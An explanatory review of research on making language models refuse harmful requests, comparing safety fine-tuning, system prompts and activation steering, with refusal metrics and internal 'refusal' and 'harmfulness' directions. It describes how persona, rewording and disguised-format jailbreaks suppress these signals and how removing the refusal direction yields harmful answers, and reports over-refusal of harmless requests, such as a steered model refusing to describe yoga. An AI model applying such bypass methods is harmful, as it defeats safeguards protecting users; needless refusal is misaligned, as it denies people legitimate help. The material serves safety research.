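# Steering, safety fine-tuning and system prompts as ways to make language models refuse harmful requests

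## What are the three ways to make a model refuse, and how are they scored?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and picking one. Companies build chat assistants on these models and want them to answer ordinary requests but decline a small class of harmful ones, such as requests for weapon instructions or working malware. Researchers call this refusal, and a model without safety training does little of it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested one such model, Google's open Gemma-2-9B, on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. The model complied with 72.1% of them.

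There are three ways to make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer can train the model further to refuse them (safety fine-tuning), the company that deploys the model can put written instructions before every conversation (a safety system prompt), or whoever runs the model can change its internal numbers while it computes an answer (steering). Comparing these methods requires a rough picture of what happens inside the model and a way to score refusals. Scoring is less settled than the percentages in most papers suggest.

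### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many refusal experiments use). A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it twice, first the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of an MLP block, a small network that works on one token at a time. With x for a token's vector as it enters a layer:

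x̃ = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP blocks. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the vectors that the weights produce from one particular text, so they differ every time. Each of the methods acts on a different ingredient:

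| Method | What changes | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | The weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Before use; the change stays in place for every later conversation |
| Safety system prompt | The text the model reads | The deployer, by editing a text field | At the start of each conversation |
| Steering | The activations | Whoever controls the software that runs the model | During the computation, token by token |

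Chat software wraps each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For steering, these markers are a natural place to look for the decision to refuse, because the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, and adjusts the weights to make the target answers more probable. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), for example, refusals made up only about a tenth of the training signal. Answers to harmless requests, many of which were near-copies of the harmful ones with a safe object swapped in, made up another 16%, and general instruction data the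 remaining 73.5%. Developers include harmless requests because a model that sees a certain kind of phrasing only alongside refusals may learn to refuse any request phrased that way.

The second stage is preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The most familiar version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood after the supervised stage. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

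loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the current model's probability of answer y, π₀(y) is the frozen copy's probability of the same answer, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to the frozen copy. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly change the weights most.

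Neuwinger and colleagues drew their pairs from the fine-tuned model. They sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and kept a pair if the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, they marked the helpful answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model never complied with them after the supervised stage. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, an open Swiss model, concerned harmful prompts, so the second stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

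The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit that reading. On harmful prompts in 60 languages, the rate of unsafe compliance fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after the supervised stage and was 2.0% after DPO. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 14.1% after the supervised stage, then fell to 5.3% after DPO. DPO helped less with Olmo-3-7B, another open model, whose refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4% and then fell only to 19.8%. General ability also declined, at least with this training mix. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 84.0% to 67.9%, and DPO recovered barely any of the loss.

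Nguyen and colleagues compared plain supervised training, supervised training in which the model also learns to explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, a preference-training method that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

### The safety system prompt

A safety system prompt gives the model written instructions without changing its weights. One sample wording from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, is "Refuse requests that may enable harm". Attention blocks carry information from the prompt's tokens into the processing of the user's request. The prompt has an effect because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions in the system prompt, so the method depends on fine-tuning even when the deployer does none.

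Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names a priority, such as safety. An explicit one states a condition, such as declining when the request could enable physical harm. The most detailed level adds a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. Prompts that asked for refusal had a limited effect. Over a large pool of harmful, harmless and conflicting requests, they raised the share of refusals to 20.8%, from 15.5% under prompts with other priorities.

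The main appeal of a system prompt is that editing it takes minutes and needs no training run. However, anyone who has the model's weights can leave the system prompt out, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

### Steering and the refusal direction

Steering needs a vector to add, and the standard way to get one for refusal goes back to the same work by Arditi and colleagues. They ran each of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every closing template token. Then, for a given layer and token position, they computed

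v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This method is called difference-in-means extraction. The subtraction roughly cancels what the two sets of prompts share, such as the chat format and being English instructions, and leaves how they differ. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector. The researchers tested all the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while otherwise disturbing the model least. This vector is the refusal direction. The method has barely changed since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 prompts of each kind and rescaled the difference to length 1.

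To steer, the software adds the vector to the residual stream during the computation:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation at the chosen layer and α the strength. A positive α pushes toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance. Suppose, in a toy model with two numbers per token, that harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and with α = 1 a harmless request at (1.2, 0.7) moves to (3.2, 0.7), which is where harmful requests usually sit. The later layers then treat it much as they would treat a harmful request.

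When Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, across all token positions, real models began to refuse even harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from every layer suppressed refusal of harmful requests in all 13 models tested, which is evidence that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

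The yoga answer shows why nobody would want to deploy this version as it stands, since it applies the same vector to every request. The main response to this problem is gated steering, which applies the vector only when a detector on the activations flags the request. The subtraction also doesn't show whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal, because the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in both respects. Later work separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

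Researchers choose α by trial, because a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large can severely damage the model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised safety training, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% without steering to 16.5% at α = 5 and zero at α = 10. Gemma-2-9B, after the same training, stayed at 53 to 55% throughout. Values of α can't be compared across papers, because some researchers add the raw difference vector and others add a rescaled one.

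### Two error rates

The most common score for a defence is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attack prompts that end in harmful compliance. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, and 66 of them report this rate. Some test sets consist of plain harmful requests. Others use jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to comply with something it would otherwise refuse. A model can do well on plain requests but badly on jailbreaks.

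A model can get a perfect zero on this score by refusing everything, so a second score, over-refusal, measures the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Many papers measure over-refusal on XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Only the 250 safe questions count toward over-refusal, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains.

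Models with the same first score can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each complied with 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the matching harmless prompts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

Measuring over-refusal also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which requests are harmless. When Neuwinger and colleagues showed their prompts to human safety experts, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. The benchmark therefore counts some refusals as over-refusal that many people would consider reasonable caution.

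### Telling requests apart, or just refusing more

Suppose a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. Has it become better at the task, or only more reluctant to answer? The two error rates don't settle this by themselves. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, does it with two further numbers. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses (hits) and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses (false alarms). Then

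d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The formulas assume that every request produces some amount of internal evidence for refusing, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. The amounts for safe and unsafe requests form two overlapping bell curves, with unsafe requests higher on average. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in units of their spread. The refusal criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, so a model with a lower c refuses both safe and unsafe requests more readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to models' decisions to act and calls a positive c conservative, meaning slow to act. When the act is refusing, a model that is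 conservative in this sense is permissive, because it is slow to refuse.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones has z values of 1.28 and −0.84, which give d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ −0.22. If a stricter prompt raises the refusal rates to 97% and 41%, the z values become 1.88 and −0.23, so d′ ≈ 2.11 and c ≈ −0.83. The prompt has lowered the threshold for refusing. Someone who looked only at unsafe requests would report that failures had fallen from 10% to 3%, but the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones no better than before.

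Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 as their prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a default, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Fine-tuning can raise d′. Calculated from Neuwinger and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B, d′ rose from roughly 2.7 before training to 3.2 after the supervised stage and 3.7 after DPO, which means the curves moved apart. This calculation is rough and covers only one model and one training set. It counts every harmful prompt that did not end in unsafe compliance as refused, which is a little generous.

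The formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide, which nobody has checked for most models. d′ also depends on how hard the test requests are, so comparisons across benchmarks mean little. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers add half a refusal and one request to the counts for each set. With that correction, a model that refuses all of 200 unsafe requests gets z ≈ 2.81, while one that refuses all of 15 gets only 1.86. A perfect record therefore gives a lower d′ on a small test than on a large one, which matters for the three proprietary models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

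Both numbers also measure behaviour rather than understanding, so a model that recognises a harmful request but responds with a clarifying question or a safe alternative counts as not having refused.

### What counts as a refusal

For all of these scores, a person or, more often, a program has to label thousands of answers. The simplest method is string matching, which searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Alternatively, a second language model, called a model judge, classifies the answer. Some researchers don't use the full answer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chose its steering vectors by comparing the probability that the first word is a typical refusal word with the probability that it is anything else.

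String matching misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a phrase matcher missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on how the model had been trained, and it missed the most in the models that seemed to refuse least. String matching also does not measure whether an answer without a stock phrase is harmful. Wan and colleagues describe a request for fake news that produced an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, which a string matcher counts as a successful attack.

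Model judges make different errors, and the worst come from using them to measure something they weren't designed to detect. Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal in one fine-tuned Gemma model on XSTest and got 36.0% with string matching but 0.0% with Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta. Llama Guard classifies whether text is harmful, and needless refusals are harmless, so it flagged none of them. The same classifier does better at measuring attack success, which depends on whether the answer is harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement between Llama Guard and the consensus of two human raters on 97 answers, with all five errors overstating the attacker's success. Finer distinctions are harder to judge. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted answers into six types, including clarification and safe help, and a human rater agreed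 with the automatic label on 68.6% of a sample of 105.

Wan and colleagues measured the overall effect of the choice of evaluator by scoring identical answers with eight evaluators from the literature. Under one attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two evaluators even disagreed about which model was weaker. Part of the reason was that one of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. By all eight measures, removing the refusal direction produced more harmful answers than that attack, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. The choice among these evaluators doesn't change that result, but a gap of two or three points between defences means little unless the same evaluator scored both and a person has checked a sample of its labels.

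## Does a model that recognises harm also refuse?

A model that recognises harm does not reliably refuse. Chat models sometimes answer requests that their activations mark as harmful, and sometimes refuse requests that their activations mark as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, traced these mismatches to two signals at different places in the prompt. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, activations at the last token of the user's instruction mainly encode whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template tokens after it mainly encode whether the model will refuse. Recognition here means only that the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not that the model understands harm as a person would.

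### Four kinds of request

Zhao and colleagues looked at these two positions because deleting the template tokens after the instruction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The model can use the whole request at both positions, but this drop in refusals means it probably decides whether to refuse partly while processing the template tokens.

To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues collected plain requests, with no jailbreaks, and sorted them by harmfulness and by whether the model refused. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed the other. In both clusters the model's behaviour matches the harmfulness of the request, so only its mistakes, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, can separate the two signals. The researchers therefore measured, at each layer, which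 cluster each mistake lay closer to.

At the last instruction token, requests clustered by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to the harmful ones it had refused, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless ones it had answered. At the last template token, requests clustered by whether the model had refused them, so a harmful request that it had answered lay among the harmless ones. The team also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

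The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* includes a counterargument based on another reading of the template-token result. Those tokens may also encode harmfulness, and the model may answer some harmful requests because it has misjudged them by that point. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers tested it with steering.

### The reply inversion test

The harmfulness direction is computed with the usual difference in means, but at the last instruction token. It is quite different from the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. However, adding either vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show that the vectors do different things.

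The reply inversion test gets around this by asking a question to which a harmful request calls for a yes. The prompt states what the user wants and asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| What the user wants | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
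| To make a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No (vector added) |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No (vector added) |

The harmfulness vector can change the model's answer about whether a request is harmful, either from harmless to harmful or the reverse. With the refusal vector, the model still mostly answers "No" for harmless requests, which the researchers took as a sign that its judgement of harm had not changed.

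In a forum discussion of the work, a reader objected that "refusal" in this test means answering "No", whereas a true refusal would decline to answer the question. On that view, the refusal direction had not produced a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal. The authors confirmed that the refusal rate in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They said the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, which is to make the model produce words of refusal, and that the context determines whether those words decline a request or just say no. They added that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", a steered model may decline to answer in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

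Given this reply, the test is still good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. If the refusal vector pushes the model toward the word "No", the model would answer "No" about the cake whether or not its judgement had changed. The bomb example suggests that the vector does this, because adding it changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", and a push toward refusal is unlikely to make a bomb seem harmless.

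The harmfulness result has also been hard to reproduce on one newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along harmfulness flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a rerun that used a matched vector length and a random direction for comparison. In that rerun, steering along harmfulness pushed answers toward "safe".

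A harmfulness direction may pick up wording as well as meaning. In an exploratory forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tested how well such directions rank harmful prompts above harmless ones at different points in the training of Olmo-3-7B. Near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, the score was already around 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished model scored high on the rewritten prompts too, so its direction captures more than vocabulary, but a high score on ordinary test prompts is weak evidence that a model recognises harm.

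### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower refusal while the model still recognises the harm, as could happen if recognition and refusal are separate. They also built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls into. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of its best results, and the two detectors were often closer on other kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also has little effect on its harmfulness signal.

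Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined the two signals more closely, using directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separate in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. Where they are nearly perpendicular, a prompt can activate one without the other. Qwen-2.5-7B has no such peak in the middle, and the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of its layers. (In a comparison of five model families, the same paper lists Qwen among the models whose directions are more entangled at the prompt, which is hard to square with those figures.)

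They then measured successful jailbreaks from three families: prompts that give the model a persona, prompts that reword the request, and prompts that disguise it in another format. The late layers of Llama showed these patterns:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Signals while the model writes a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Both strong |
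| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewording | Below the level of harmless prompts | Present | Both strong |
| Disguised format | Near zero | Suppressed | Both weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

The rewording prompts activated the refusal direction, but the model still complied, so a refusal signal at the prompt does not guarantee a refusal. In Qwen, persona and rewording prompts kept both signals at moderate to high levels. The conclusion that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both directions therefore fits Llama better than Qwen.

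The last column required new directions, because a model that is writing an answer is in a different state from one that has just read a prompt. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed

harmfulness while answering = (mean on harmful answers) − (mean on harmless answers)

refusal while answering = (mean on refusals) − (mean on harmful answers)

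The refusal formula compares different answers to the same harmful prompts, so the content of the prompt largely cancels out. Removing the prompt-side refusal direction from the model produced the harmful answers.

By these measures, the model often recognises harm once it has started a harmful answer, even if it did not recognise the prompt as harmful, yet it continues the answer. Chua and colleagues think that the refusal signal arrives too late, after the prompt has already committed the model to complying. This finding calls for caution because the researchers built the harmfulness direction from harmful answers, so almost any harmful answer should score high on it. The result shows that a monitor could use the activations to detect what kind of text the model is writing, but not that the model's own refusal mechanism has access to that information.

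### How much reaches the decision to refuse

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model was instructed to withhold an answer. A simple linear decoder recovered the answer perfectly from the token at which the model refused, although the model never gave it. Decoding a signal from the activations therefore doesn't show that the signal affects refusal. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see whether refusal changes too.

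Reblitz-Richardson studied how models represent moral content, mainly in Olmo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. Directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text were almost in their final position by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so it seems to have formed largely during fine-tuning. It is located at the template token just before the answer, where activations in all four models tested vary along the equivalent of only about 8 to 15 independent dimensions.

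The main experiment used pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request's run into the other's and measured how far this moved two internal readouts, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The next step was to copy only the part of the activations that lay along k moral directions, and to calculate

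R(k) = (effect of copying only k moral directions) / (effect of copying everything)

| Moral directions copied (k) | R(k) for moral judgement | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The model's moral judgements use more of the moral content as more becomes available, while refusal levels off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal rather than the broader moral content. But the harm direction leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained, some of which could come from topic or phrasing.

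The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the overall gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether there is a gap. Olmo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so it is an odd model to use for generalising about refusal.

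In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so its refusals appear to depend on moral content broadly. Removing Llama's refusal direction also cut its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random edits of the same size barely changed it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive. Those for GPT-OSS-20B suggest a narrow harm signal, but the evidence is only correlational. How much a model's recognition of harm affects its refusals seems to vary between models.

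### What this predicts for each method

Steering along the refusal direction should mostly change how readily a model refuses. Suppose that adding the vector raises the evidence for refusing by the same amount, a, for every request, measured in units of the curves' spread. Then

z(H) rises by a, and z(FA) rises by a

so d′ stays the same and c falls by a. Adding the harmfulness direction to every request would not improve selectivity either, because the model would start treating the cake as dangerous. Gated steering could, if its detector reads the harmfulness signal, and it should help most with requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway.

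A deployer who uses a safety system prompt can't choose which signal it changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that c fell while d′ stayed nearly constant. A change in refusal alone would produce this pattern, but their behavioural scores can't show where in the model the change occurred.

Ordinary safety fine-tuning rewards the right output however the model arrives at it, so it may improve the model's recognition of harm, strengthen the link from recognition to refusal, or just make refusals more common. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model that still represents harm but fails to use that representation needs a better link to refusal, while one whose representation of harm has degraded needs more or better safety data. We can't distinguish these cases by their refusal rates. Chua and colleagues trained the link directly by tying the harmfulness and refusal signals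 together.

Any method that relies on the model recognising harm will also miss the harm that the model fails to recognise. When a harmful request is in a disguised format, the harmfulness signal at the prompt is close to that of a harmless request, so a detector that checks only the prompt will probably miss it. A detector that keeps monitoring while the model writes has a better chance of catching it, but by then the model has already written part of the harmful answer.

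## What does a safety system prompt change inside the model?

A safety system prompt mainly makes a model more likely to refuse. There is little evidence that it helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Two separate studies, one of activations and one of behaviour, reached this conclusion, but they support each other less than their similar wording suggests.

### Activations with and without a safety prompt

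In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) considered two possible explanations of why safety prompts reduce harmful answers. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests it would otherwise miss. Or the model might already recognise them but answer anyway, in which case the prompt only has to make refusal more likely.

To test this, the researchers needed harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise similar. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture moments on a family trip with a camera. They dropped the pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of about 14 tokens each.

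Eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters then answered every question 20 times, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. The first was the official Llama 2 prompt, which includes instructions to answer safely and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The second was Mistral's official prompt, which is similar but shorter. The third was just the opening of the Llama 2 prompt, which mentions safety only in the phrase "while being safe".

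The table shows five of the eight models. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful questions that the model answered at least once in 20 tries, and the second is the share of harmless questions that it refused at least once.

| Model | No prompt | Llama 2 prompt | Mistral prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% / 4% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 10% |
| Vicuna | 21% / 1% | 5% / 8% | 2% / 6% | 5% / 5% |
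| Orca 2 | 54% / 0% | 2% / 4% | 2% / 6% | 3% / 9% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 65% / 0% | 20% / 5% | 31% / 0% | 55% / 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% / 0% | 12% / 2% | 21% / 1% | 29% / 1% |

The benefit depends heavily on the model. Llama 2 had been through extensive safety training and already refused every harmful question, so the prompts could only add false refusals. The short prompt worked well for Orca 2 but hardly at all for Mistral v0.1. The rates look high partly because a question counts as a failure if any of its 20 answers goes wrong. With the Llama 2 prompt, Mistral v0.1 complied in about 2% of its individual answers to harmful questions, down from 52% without a prompt.

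Zheng and colleagues examined the top-layer activation at the last input token, which the model uses to choose the first word of its answer. They reduced each activation to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In plots of these numbers, a straight line could largely separate harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt. Adding a prompt moved both groups in similar directions, partly toward more frequent refusal, without noticeably increasing the distance between them. The researchers therefore concluded that the models already recognised the harm and that the prompts raised the overall probability of refusing.

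This conclusion relies on judging separation from plots, which show only part of the activations. The two plotted components accounted for 55% of the variation in Llama 2 and 23% in Code Llama. The next four components showed no clear separation either, with or without a prompt. Zheng and colleagues also note that the movement toward refusal was more visible for harmful questions than for harmless ones. If so, the prompts may have separated the groups along the refusal direction by an amount too small to notice in a plot.

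### Training the prompt to separate requests

A handwritten prompt can push every request toward refusal. Zheng and colleagues developed directed representation optimization (DRO) to produce a prompt that pushes only the harmful ones. DRO leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the model receives in place of the prompt's words.

DRO first finds the refusal direction. It reduces each activation x to its four main components, g(x), and fits a logistic regression that predicts how often the model refused each question:

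f(x) = w · g(x) + b

Here w is the refusal direction, and a higher f means a more likely refusal. Unlike the difference-in-means vector, w comes from the model's actual refusals rather than from labels of harm.

Training then starts from the embeddings of an ordinary written prompt. For each question, DRO compares f under the trained prompt with f under the original one:

Δ = f(x with the trained prompt) − f(x with the original prompt)

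loss = −log σ(Δ) if the question is harmful, and −log σ(−Δ) if it is harmless

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The loss falls when harmful questions move toward refusal and harmless ones move away from it. Suppose a new prompt simply moved everything toward refusal by Δ = 2. The loss would be 0.13 on harmful questions but 2.13 on harmless ones, an average of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for leaving the prompt unchanged. Becoming readier to refuse across the board is therefore worse than doing nothing.

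The full loss has two more terms. One has the same form but uses a second regression, which predicts whether a question is harmful. This term is meant to preserve the model's ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. The other penalises changes outside the four components, because unrestricted changes there can damage the model's answers.

Zheng and colleagues trained on the same 200 questions and tested on other sets. These are the averages over the eight models for the Llama 2 prompt:

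| | No prompt | Original prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Compliance on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful questions | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Refusal of new harmless questions | not compared here | 7.1% | 2.0% |

After DRO, models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. A change in readiness to refuse can't produce both effects by itself. Quality on ordinary instructions barely changed, with a win rate against an older OpenAI model of 62.5% before DRO and 63.5% after. Mistral v0.1 accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement in the AdvBench average, as its compliance rate fell from 62% to 6%. The improvement on MaliciousInstruct was spread more evenly across models.

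The researchers also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. Compliance on AdvBench was 10.0% without the refusal term, almost the same as before training, and 0.5% without the harmfulness term. Training the prompt to keep harmful and harmless questions apart therefore barely reduced compliance unless the training also moved them along the refusal direction. This is better evidence than the plots that these models could already recognize harmful requests, at least ones as clear-cut as these.

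A DRO prompt is a list of vectors, so a deployer can't type it into a text field and needs software access to the model's embeddings to use it. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the closest word fragment to each trained vector, 18 of their 24 prompts matched the original wording exactly, and the other six differed slightly. The improvement came from small shifts in the vectors that the written text does not capture.

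### Seventy-two prompts, scored by behaviour

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether system prompts help models distinguish unsafe from safe requests, but they did not look inside the models. Across three levels of prompt clarity, discriminability (d′) stayed nearly flat while the refusal criterion (c) fell. They combined these levels with eight families of prompt, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing, clarifying unclear requests, relying on evidence, following higher-ranking instructions, treating quoted text as data, offering safe help, and analysing harmful text without acting on it. Three wordings of each combination made 72 prompts, and ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt.

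They summarised the effects with partial η², which takes the variation that the other factors leave unexplained and gives the share that one factor accounts for:

| Factor | Partial η² for the refusal criterion (c) | Partial η² for discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts, with an average c of 0.30 compared with 0.55. Average discrimination (d′) varied much less, from 2.25 under the evidence prompts to 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts, but it ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 across the ten open models. A deployer who wants better discrimination would gain far more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

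The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost, but the main pattern holds without them. For the ten open models alone, prompt family had a partial η² of 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′. For all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the values were 0.215 and 0.060.

The d′ scores may also underestimate some prompts, because neither asking a clarifying question nor offering a safe alternative counts as a refusal. The clarification prompts raised the share of answers that asked a clarifying question from 32.3% to 47.4%, and the safe-help prompts raised the share that offered a safe alternative from 2.8% to 6.8%. A prompt can therefore lower d′ while improving how the model handles an unsafe request, which may partly explain why the clarification prompts scored only 2.28.

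### How well the two studies fit together

Zheng and colleagues compared a safety prompt with no prompt, while Gupta and Tanwisuth left the no-prompt condition out of their statistical tests and compared prompts with one another. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that rewording a prompt does little to improve d′, but their tests do not measure the effect of adding a prompt where there was none.

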